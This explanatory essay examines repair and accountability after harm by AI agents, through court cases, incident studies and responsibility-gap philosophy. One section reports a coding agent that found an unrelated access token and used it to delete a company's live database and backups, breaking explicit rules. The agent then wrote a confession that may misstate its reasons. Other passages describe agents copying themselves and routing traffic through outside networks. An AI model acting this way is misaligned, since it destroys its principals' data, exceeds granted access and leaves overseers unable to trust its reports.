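# Repair after harm by AI agents, and the limits of accountability

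## What does it mean to repair harm done by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that runs on an AI model and takes actions, such as sending, buying, deleting or deciding, with little step-by-step human direction. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a holiday. The agent picks a destination, searches for rooms, books the flights and downloads the boarding passes. When an agent gets a task wrong, someone may lose money, data, health or reputation. Repair is the whole response to that harm, including acknowledging what happened, establishing who is responsible, giving the injured party a remedy and fixing whatever caused it.

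Most of these elements appear in a small Canadian dispute over a plane ticket, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the same website, where the policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada did not grant it.

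Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. They still disagreed about the refund. The airline offered a C$200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

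Moffatt then brought a claim before the tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

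Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer reasonable care and had not taken it in making sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's misleading answer and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The tribunal ordered payment of C$812.02 within 14 days, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 that the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges. By the tribunal's own method, the award appears to be C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices add up to C$1,640.36 but Rivers used C$1,630.36.

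Lawyers in other countries still start from this ruling. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, turn to it when they ask whether a company is liable for its chatbot's misleading statements. But it is a weaker precedent about AI than its fame suggests. An airline spokesperson said that the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available, as National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* notes, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot also took no action itself, but only gave a wrong answer that Moffatt then acted on.

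Even so, the roles in the dispute recur with AI agents. Air Canada was the deployer, the organisation or person who puts a system to work for a purpose. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds the model or agent, and it may be the deployer itself or a distant supplier. No separate developer took part in Moffatt's case. The litigator Meghan Bridges told National Magazine that whether a developer owes anything to a customer who never bought its product was "the big unanswered question". Moffatt was the affected person, a term for anyone who suffers the harm, whether or not they used the system or have a contract with its maker.

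Moffatt received a remedy, which can be restored data, a reversed decision, money or an apology. A remedy is restitution if it returns the injured party to their previous position, and compensation if it gives them something of value for an irreversible loss. The update the airline promised would have been a correction, which is a change to the model, agent or product meant to stop the harm from recurring.

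Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Air Canada had to do this before the tribunal. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) take the same idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens and apply it to AI agents. They warn that a log of what a system did may be evidence in such a procedure but cannot replace it.

### What changes when the software acts

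Moffatt had bought a ticket from the airline, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, knew whose chatbot it was, and had an opponent that could afford to pay. A person harmed by an AI agent may have none of these advantages.

AI agents can affect people who never agreed to their use. A booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, an example from Shi and DiFranzo, and a workplace agent may edit a record that a colleague depends on. In such cases, the person who needs a remedy is not the person who authorised the action. The company running the agent may hold a complete technical record while the affected person has received no notice, has no reference number and does not know where to complain. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), work on aligning models with human values has so far focused on the relationship between the provider and the user rather than on third parties.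 Contracts offer third parties little help because they bind only those who sign them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that, unless a contract provides for outsiders, their remedy comes "if at all" from the common law, the body of rules that judges have developed.

There is some evidence that outsiders can find little public information about how to repair harm done by AI agents or challenge their actions. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, with some technical manuals and governance frameworks. They could clearly see what tools the agent acted through in 40 of them, and how the system recorded its actions in 37. Only 2 clearly described a way to undo or make good an effect on the outside world. Only 1 clearly described how a person could challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than a working agent. The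 sample was not random, a single researcher did the main coding, and companies may have procedures they do not publish, so the counts do not show how many procedures exist. Still, a complaint procedure is of little use to affected people if they cannot find it.

Agents also act fast and in many copies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case in which no one means any harm, but a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's data service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it.

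Working out who did what is even harder when several agents are involved. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who accepts an agent's suggestion to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, and these call on other companies' models for help. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been running through nearby access points, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and one that approved a routing cannot be matched to any owner. Such multiplication is plausible. Arbel and colleagues point out that Kimi K2.5, a model already in use when they wrote, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task.

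AI agents also own nothing. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, started its analysis from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, as the law firm Freshfields reports. Responsibility has to fall on people and companies. Arbel and colleagues would change this by creating a new kind of corporation, owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued in its own name. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission has raised legal personality for AI as a possible and "perhaps radical" option. It also listed reasons against the idea, including that developers might use such systems as shields against liability and that it would be difficult to give an AI system funds to meet a claim.

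The Air Canada case shows why the funds matter. If Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, Moffatt would have been owed C$812.02 by software that had no money to pay it.

### Who suffers, and what they lose

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gathers 695 incidents involving agents and bots from two public repositories of AI harm reports. The true number must be higher. Of 30 incidents checked with "agent" in their titles, only six appeared in both repositories, which suggests that others appear in neither.

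*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts them by the living entity harmed most directly: an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. Objects do not count, so if an agent deletes a database, the sufferer is whoever needed the data. For repair, it is more useful to sort cases by the sufferer's relationship to the agent, because this largely determines whom they can turn to.

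The user started the agent and usually has an agreement with the company that supplies it. The householder visited by the FBI is a user. A company that gives a coding agent access to its own records and loses them is user, deployer and affected party at once. The deployer's customer deals with a business that happens to use an agent, as Moffatt did, and can at least complain to that business. A stranger has dealt with neither deployer nor developer. Examples are the other customers of the overloaded data service and the outside organisations whose systems OpenAI and Anthropic models entered in 2026. Sometimes the harm is spread across the public, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeatedly produced offensive content. Then there may be no one with a loss large enough to pursue, which leaves regulators or campaign groups to act.

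The kind of loss also matters, since money is easy to return but a death can't be undone. The examples below come from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a study of the aftermath of 1,060 incidents. The examples involve many types of AI system, most simpler than today's agents, but an agent can cause any of these losses.

| Kind of harm | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
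| Money | The delivery company DoorDash faced a class action over misleading tipping practices | DoorDash paid $2.5 million |
| Data | AI training data included personal images of Australian children, without consent | Companies removed the images |
| Body and mind | Megan Garcia's son died by suicide after an emotional attachment to a Character AI chatbot | Garcia sued the company for negligence |
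| Reputation | Google's autocomplete suggestions harmed an entrepreneur's reputation | A Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 |
| Rights | The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition technology | A federal regulator banned it from doing so for five years |

One incident can fall under several of these headings. If an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page and sends a customer's files to an attacker, the customer immediately loses control of the data and may later lose money or reputation.

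### Fixing the product and repairing the injury

In the DoorDash and Google cases, the company had to pay. In the Rite Aid and Australian children's cases, the recorded outcome was a change in what a company did with its technology or data. Either a remedy or a correction can happen without the other.

Air Canada's case shows that a remedy can address the system without compensating the person harmed, or the reverse. In February 2023 the airline promised by email to correct its chatbot, which may have settled the matter for future passengers, but it gave Moffatt no refund. A year later the tribunal ordered a refund but required no change to the chatbot. Xiao and colleagues cite the airline as an example of a company that acknowledges a problem and promises to update its system, but they add that such acknowledgments do not always come with substantive commitments.

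Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay for good, which was about as complete a correction as possible but gave nothing to the people Tay had already insulted. Across the 1,060 incidents, Xiao and colleagues found changes to an AI system's design in about 11% and compensation in about 6%. These figures are rough because they rest largely on press reports, which miss private settlements and unannounced fixes, and because a language model did most of the sorting.

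A fine is better understood as a form of accountability than as a remedy. It makes the company answer for its conduct and may push it towards a correction, but it leaves the injured person no better off. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of Facebook users, the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook ended in a $5 billion fine and a 20-year consent order. Xiao and colleagues class both fines and compensation as remedies, but they note that fines generally go to regulators and not to the people harmed.

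Engineers can fall into a similar confusion, because an agent that fails at a task will often try again, and this can look like recovery. Shi and DiFranzo count retrying only as reliability, because a second attempt does nothing about the effects of the first. After an agent has sent an email or cancelled a booking, repeating the task may make things worse.

Correcting an agent and giving a remedy also require different knowledge. To correct an agent, the developer or deployer has to find out why it went wrong, which can take a long time and may not succeed, but they don't need to know whom it hurt. To give a remedy, someone has to know who lost what, but they can often do this before the technical cause is found. Air Canada could work out what it owed Moffatt without understanding its chatbot, because it needed only the two ticket prices, the bereavement fare, and the tax rates.

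## What should repair achieve, and how often does it?

A refund could make up for Moffatt's loss because the loss was a sum of money. Someone who loses a job, a relative or private files because of an AI system may also need an explanation, medical care or some assurance that the same thing will not happen to anyone else. Researchers and international lawyers have listed what a full response should include, and incident records give a rough idea of how often each part happens.

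### Goals and forms of repair

Xiao and colleagues group responses to AI harm under four goals, which cover ten kinds of action. Acknowledgment makes the harm visible through public outcry or statements from the party responsible. Attribution establishes who is responsible through investigations and lawsuits. Remedy covers compensation for the people harmed and punishment, such as fines, criminal charges and dismissals. Reform is meant to prevent a recurrence, and includes redesigning the system, removing content or recalling a product, retiring a product for good, and changing laws or company policies. The goals need not come in this order. A company may redesign its product before anyone has established who was at fault, and may never compensate the people harmed.

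There is an older list in human rights law. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), which the Assembly adopted in December 2005, names five forms of reparation:

- Restitution includes giving back property or a job. If an AI agent deletes a firm's files, recovering them from a backup is restitution.
- Compensation covers any damage that can be assessed in money, including physical and mental harm, lost opportunities, lost earnings, and the cost of lawyers and medical care.
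- Rehabilitation means medical and psychological care, as well as legal and social services.
- Satisfaction includes stopping a continuing violation, establishing the facts and making them public, apologising publicly, and imposing sanctions on those liable.
- Guarantees of non-repetition are reforms, such as codes of conduct for businesses or changes to the laws that allowed the violation.

The principles concern gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the law of armed conflict, and they create no new legal duties. A company whose database was deleted by an agent could not rely on them in court. They are still a useful checklist, and some of them suit AI agents well. Under them, a person counts as a victim whether or not anyone identifies the perpetrator, which matters if nobody can trace an agent to its owner. Victims may also seek information about what caused the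 harm.

Xiao and colleagues cite the UN text but do not match their ten actions to its five forms, and the two lists correspond only loosely. None of the ten actions corresponds to rehabilitation, so their figures cannot show how often victims received counselling or medical care. The lists also classify fines differently, since the UN principles treat them as a form of satisfaction rather than grouping them with compensation.

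### Three ideas of justice

Which goal matters most depends partly on one's idea of justice, and Xiao and colleagues draw on three traditions. Punitive justice holds that wrongdoers should face consequences in proportion to the harm. Restorative justice focuses on what the people harmed need and gives them a say in the response, which may include acknowledgment, dialogue and restitution. Transformative justice aims to change the conditions that made the harm possible, such as racism or economic injustice, by reforming institutions and redistributing power.

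Suppose a travel company's AI agent cancels the flight of a stranger, who then misses a funeral. On a punitive view, a regulator should fine the company if it broke the rules. On a restorative view, the company should explain what happened, ask the passenger what would help, apologise and cover the costs. On a transformative view, someone should also ask why the airline accepted a cancellation the passenger had not approved, and why passengers have no say in the rules for such agents.

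These three traditions can support the same action for different reasons. A public apology may meet a victim's need for recognition and also damage the company's reputation. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the traditions to interpret what happens after harm, but do not assign each action to one of them. Punishment is particularly difficult to apply when an AI agent causes harm, because it is meant for someone who deserves it, and perhaps nobody chose the harmful act.

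### Where the goals conflict

A confidential settlement can compensate the victim while hiding what caused the harm. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes a lawsuit by civil society groups over antisemitic suggestions from Google's autocomplete, which ended in a mediated settlement whose terms remain undisclosed. Claimants may have good reasons to accept secrecy, such as avoiding years in court or protecting their own privacy. But secrecy keeps other people with similar injuries from learning what went wrong or what their own claims might be worth.

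Settlements can be public, so that outsiders can read what each side agreed. When authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books to train AI models, the parties filed their terms in court in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, destroy the datasets containing pirated material and certify that it had done so. The deal released the company only from past claims. It combined money for the people harmed with a change in the company's practice.

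The prospect of punishment can also discourage a company from admitting what happened. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to California regulators. Pi and colleagues do not establish why, but a company has a reason to say little if it expects its words to be used against it. California still suspended Cruise's permit, and in 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million penalty to the US road safety agency and settled with the victim for between $8 million and $12 million.

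Individual remedies can reduce the pressure on an organisation to reform. In Arkansas, a scoring algorithm sharply cut the hours of home care that disabled and older people received through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. State officials made adjustments for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit or change to the algorithm, so people with the same problem but no lawyer could not get help this way.

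Reform can also leave some people worse off. New Zealand's health service used a tool that gave some weight to ethnicity when ranking patients for surgery, to address unequal access to care. Critics called this discriminatory. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but the service announced in August 2024 that it would stop using it. Withdrawing the tool satisfied its critics but may have left the patients it was meant to help waiting longer.

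### What followed 1,060 incidents

To find out how often each response occurs, Xiao and colleagues read all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They judged that 671 had led to something tangible beyond words, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. They built their list of ten actions from a random 200 of these, then read 20 more and found no new kinds of action.

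They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to code all 1,060 incidents. For each one, the model read a summary and the linked news articles, extracted who had done what, and marked which of the ten actions had occurred. The researchers also labelled 200 incidents by hand, 20 for each kind of action. The model matched their labels for 87% of actions and 79% of the groups that took them.

Acknowledgment occurred in 54% of incidents, attribution in 47%, reform in 28% and remedy in 15%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can count towards several goals.

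| Goal | Kind of action | Incidents | Share | Most frequent actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
| Acknowledgment | Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Attribution | Legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Remedy | Punishment | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments (101) |
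| Remedy | Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Reform | Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Reform | Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Reform | Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |
| Reform | Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments (54) |

For every incident in which AI companies paid compensation, there were about nine in which they made statements. People harmed by a system they had not used were less visible than its users, and brought legal action in 27 incidents, compared with 84 for users. Xiao and colleagues found almost no evidence that anyone consulted either group when deciding how to respond.

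### Testing the figures

The 54% for acknowledgment covers more than admissions of causing harm. It includes public outcry, and it counts a company's denials and justifications along with its apologies. For example, when Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, it released vehicle logs that suggested driver error. Xiao and colleagues class this as a statement by the party responsible, although Tesla was rejecting responsibility.

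Companies say even less in their financial reports. US-listed companies must tell investors about important risks, but *Whose Risks Count?* found that they reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 AI incidents in their own filings. In one unreported case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. This is weak evidence about acknowledgment in general, since the filings are for investors and a company may apologise elsewhere. But it suggests that people outside a company are unlikely to learn from its annual report that it has harmed them.

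The 15% figure for remedy overstates what injured people receive, because most of it is punishment. Only compensation clearly reaches them, and the 6% figure for compensation (7% in the paper's discussion section) is uncertain. The researchers checked the model's coding of compensation on only 20 incidents, and it was wrong on four. They do not report how often the model missed a payment and how often it recorded one that never happened, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

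The paper is also inconsistent about product removals and recalls, which its summary table lists under reform but its text describes under remedy. The 28% for reform must include them, because the other three kinds of reform add up to only 238 incidents, or 22%, even if none overlap. If removals counted as remedies instead, remedy could rise to roughly 26%, and reform would fall to 22% or less. The finding that reform is more common than remedy therefore depends on how removals are classified. Some belong in each group, since deleting fake nude images helps the person they depict, while recalling cars mainly protects people who have not yet been hurt.

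Compensation looks rare under either arrangement, although press reports miss private payments. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger sample of 9,705 entries from three incident databases, including AIAAIC. Financial and market responses appeared in 12.6–15.8% of the entries that could be classified, depending on the database. This category includes measures other than compensation, such as removing an app from a store. The percentages also leave out 2,803 entries in which the model used to classify them found no response to an AI incident. The results are therefore compatible with compensation being uncommon, but they do not confirm the 6% figure.

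Popchanovska and colleagues point out that the press reports lawsuits and fines more readily than engineering fixes, so corrections are probably more common than either study suggests. Timing also biases both studies. Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry, usually the first one linked to the incident, which will often appear before any settlement. Xiao and colleagues used more articles per incident, but many of the lawsuits in their data were unresolved at the time of the study.

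The databases were also built for a different purpose. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, 2025) explains that aviation safety records inspired the AI Incident Database, whose founders wanted people to learn from failures and prevent new ones. Richards accepts that the database has fallen short of this aim, but argues that its reports show how the public, companies and lawmakers respond to harm and whom people expect to take responsibility. Such records are therefore more useful for identifying kinds of response than for measuring how common they are.

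Finally, the 6% is a share of incidents, not of injured people. One class action may pay thousands of people, while some controversies in AIAAIC may involve nobody with a loss to compensate, so nobody can use these data to calculate an injured person's chance of being paid.

### What people won in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues looked only at cases where people had made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body, through lawsuits, complaints, protests or campaigns. They collected 87 candidates from the AI Incident Database, earlier research and the news, and kept 43. One researcher coded all the cases, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder about 12 cases, mainly because the first coder had missed evidence, and they settled these together.

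The study has four levels of outcome. At the individual level, people get back what they lost or receive compensation. At the system level, the organisation repairs or withdraws the AI system. At the structural level, wider policies, laws or services change. The fourth level is for cases with only symbolic results, no results or no final result yet. A case can have outcomes at more than one level.

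Counting the outcomes in the study's case list gives these totals:

| Outcome | Cases out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Restitution or compensation for individuals | 7 |
| Repair or withdrawal of the AI system | 21 |
| Structural change | 15 |
| Only a symbolic, absent or pending outcome | 13 |

Thirty disputes led to a change in a system or institution, but only seven of these also brought a remedy for individuals. No dispute brought a remedy for individuals without such a change. Some campaigns, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, had no individual victims to compensate. But even among the 26 disputes in which affected people took part, only six led to restitution or compensation.

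In the Detroit police case, reform came without a remedy for the person harmed. In 2023, officers arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect. A federal judge dismissed major parts of her lawsuit the following year, but the case contributed to changes in police policy. Similarly, Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, restricted minors' use of its chatbots before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended.

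British school-leavers had a much better result in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled exams, and an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades below teachers' assessments. After protests and legal threats, the government restored the teachers' grades within days. This came close to full restitution, and it was possible because the harm was obvious, the government was clearly responsible and the teachers' grades were already available.

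Winning in court does not always bring such a quick result. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued in 2012 over the formula that set their care budgets. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula and improve the appeals process. In March 2025, a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to oversee compliance. The work was still incomplete in 2026, 14 years after the lawsuit began. Of the 43 disputes, 13 ended in the year they started, some of them in failure, and 16 were still open in 2026.

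These counts need some caution. The study lists a McDonald's wage dispute among the seven cases with an individual remedy, but its own summary describes that litigation as ongoing. It also places Air Canada's acknowledgment of its chatbot's error after the ruling, although the tribunal's decision records an admission a year earlier. Such slips matter more because the set has only 43 cases. The researchers also chose cases for their variety and the quality of their documentation, so the totals describe these disputes, not AI harm as a whole.

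### How organisations resisted

The smaller study is more informative about why remedies are hard to obtain. Pi and colleagues identify six ways companies and public bodies resisted demands. The counts below again come from their case list, and one organisation may have used several of these ways.

| Form of resistance | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the algorithm | 20 | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called the A-level grading system "robust" and "dependable" |
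| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Idaho claimed that its care-budget formula was a trade secret |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Workday, which sells hiring software, argued that only its clients made hiring decisions |
| Denying or playing down the harm | 15 | A vice president of a US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | 9 | São Paulo argued that Brazil's data protection law did not cover facial recognition in its metro |
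| Conceding little, or late | At least 5 | Amazon continued to monitor warehouse workers in France while it appealed a €32 million fine |

These are minimum counts. For instance, the case list does not record a concession in Arkansas, although the study's text uses the state's adjustments for individual plaintiffs as an example of one. Not all resistance is improper, since an organisation may believe a claim is wrong and has a right to defend itself or to appeal. But even an unsuccessful defence can burden the other side. Users of the charity's chatbot had to prove that its harmful advice was real before the charity would take it offline, and the Idaho claimants had to go to court before they could challenge a formula they could not see.

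In 26 of the 43 disputes, the organisation denied responsibility, played down the harm, or both. Popchanovska and colleagues found open denial in only 3.3–4.4% of their classified entries. The difference is largely due to method. Pi and colleagues selected cases where someone had made a demand, which gives an organisation something to deny, and followed each case over time. Popchanovska and colleagues relied on one article per entry and did not intend to count defences in court as denial. They also note that silence and delay rarely produce a news story, so their figure is probably too low.

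Pi and colleagues found that people were more likely to get a remedy if they could trace a well-documented harm to a particular organisation. Allies, publicity, a practical alternative to the disputed system and an authority able to enforce its decisions also helped. Having one of these conditions could not easily make up for lacking another. Privacy regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024, but the company has largely avoided paying, arguing that it is outside European jurisdiction. The violations were well documented and campaigners were active, but the regulators had no way to collect the money. A count of fines reported in the news would include all of these, even if Clearview never paid them.

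Tracing harm to whoever is responsible is likely to be the biggest obstacle with AI agents. Most of the 43 disputes concerned systems that score, recognise or generate something for a known organisation. The students, for example, knew whose algorithm had lowered their grades. In the Workday dispute, responsibility was spread between Workday and the many employers that used its software, and the case was still unresolved after more than three years. An agent that calls on other companies' agents could divide responsibility further.

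### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that people harmed by AI seldom receive a public remedy. Xiao and colleagues recorded compensation in 6% of incidents, and Pi and colleagues recorded restitution or compensation in seven of 43 disputes (16%). The higher share in the second study is unsurprising because that study includes only cases where someone pressed a demand, and people who demand nothing are less likely to be paid.

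Both studies also found that organisations change or withdraw systems more often than they pay the people harmed. Payment without any change to the system may be more common than it looks, since neither study could have captured a private refund that had no wider effect.

Both studies raise doubts about whether corrections last. Xiao and colleagues note that companies rarely have to explain or maintain a decision to discontinue a product, and similar features may return in another form. Pi and colleagues report a comparable reversal in San Francisco. The city banned its own use of facial recognition in 2019, but in 2024 voters weakened city oversight by allowing police to adopt surveillance tools and seek approval up to a year later.

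The two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had done them. Sijia Xiao, the lead author of the larger study, is also an author of the smaller one, and both studies rely on what became public. Neither study measured how much of their losses people recovered or asked them whether the response was adequate, so a token payment counts the same as full compensation.

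## Who must answer when no person chose the harmful act?

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in late April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to erase the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were stored close enough to the database that they were erased too. The deletion took about nine seconds. Nobody had asked for it, and the agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

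Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for a harmful act that no person chose. The question of who should explain the act or pay for the harm is separate and often easier.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn from experience. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires knowing how it is likely to behave.
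2. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it operates, following rules that its makers did not write.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot fully predict or control what it does.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for what they could neither predict nor control.

Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to face harms for which nobody is responsible. Most of today's agents do not retrain themselves while they work, so the second step applies to them only loosely. But the argument depends mainly on the third step, and probably nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic could have predicted that particular deletion.

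Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007) by considering each party that might be held responsible. He imagined an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and they built it to make choices they would not foresee. An officer sent it out, but the more freely it picks its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine whom it kills. That leaves the aircraft, and Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. He held that someone must be answerable for deaths in war, so it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can be.

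In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that after a serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. As robots cause more harm, people will look to the robots and the companies behind them. But a robot is not a fitting target for punishment, and its makers will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher calls this lack of anyone who deserves punishment a retribution gap, and warns that people might respond by punishing scapegoats or losing confidence in the law.

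A retribution gap can remain even after the victim has received full compensation. The law can require someone to pay for harm even if they don't deserve blame or punishment, as when an employer pays for an accident that an employee caused. PocketOS needed its data back, or money for the loss, more than it needed someone to blame. None of the three arguments shows that such a loss must go uncompensated.

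### The choice to use the agent

The obvious reply to Matthias is that someone chose to put the machine to work. People can be responsible for the risk of an act without predicting the act itself. A dog's owner does not have to know whom the dog will bite, only that it may bite someone if it runs loose. Likewise, an agent with access to a token that can delete live data may one day delete that data. As Brinsa points out, someone selects the model, connects it to tools, issues its credentials and decides which actions need approval.

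Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that Matthias's gap is four separate problems. One is about blame. Two are about explanation, since users of an AI system may be unable to explain its decisions to the people affected, and officials may be unable to explain them to the public. The fourth arises before any harm, when designers and users do not know about their duty to prevent it or have too little reason to care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing both the system and the organisation around it so that the system responds to the right human reasons, and so that at least one person understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. An organisation that does not do this before deployment has made a choice that others can criticise, although this does not prove that someone is responsible in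 every case.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), which treats responsibility as a flexible practice rather than a single test of who had control. On this view, people can demand an explanation from one party and a change of conduct from another, even if neither is fully to blame. Tigard thinks the practice can even extend to the machines.

These replies work well for PocketOS, where a powerful token was stored in a file the agent could read. They work less well when a deployer took every sensible precaution and its agent still did harm through a flaw nobody knew about. Blaming that deployer would be unfair, and Tigard's flexibility doesn't make it fairer. But the injured party still has a loss, and a rule about who should bear it need not depend on finding a wrongdoer.

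### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In practice, the blame often falls on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the automation had left them with confusing information and limited control.

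The death of Elaine Herzberg is a later example of uneven blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since the driver's job was to watch the road. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

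Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, years before the criminal case ended, so compensation did not depend on deciding who deserved punishment.

An employee whose job is to approve an agent's actions may be the person most exposed to misplaced blame. If that employee has hundreds of requests to check and little information about any of them, requiring human approval may do more to expose the employee to blame than to prevent harm. At PocketOS, according to Brinsa, the cloud platform did not require a second step before the deletion. Blaming whoever left the token in the file would have been easy, but it would have overlooked the platform's role.

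### Can the agent itself make amends?

After deleting the database, the PocketOS agent wrote a confession that listed the principles it had violated. The confession restored nothing PocketOS had lost and required the agent to give up nothing, though it might look like the start of an apology. It was also weak evidence of why the agent acted, and less reliable than a log of its commands, because a language model can give a plausible but false account of its reasons.

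An agent can do some of the practical work of repair, such as restoring files from a backup, rebooking a flight or telling people about an error, but it uses resources that belong to someone else. It cannot pay compensation. It also cannot reliably promise to behave better, since another copy of the same model may do the same thing later. Only the people who control its training and permissions can change that.

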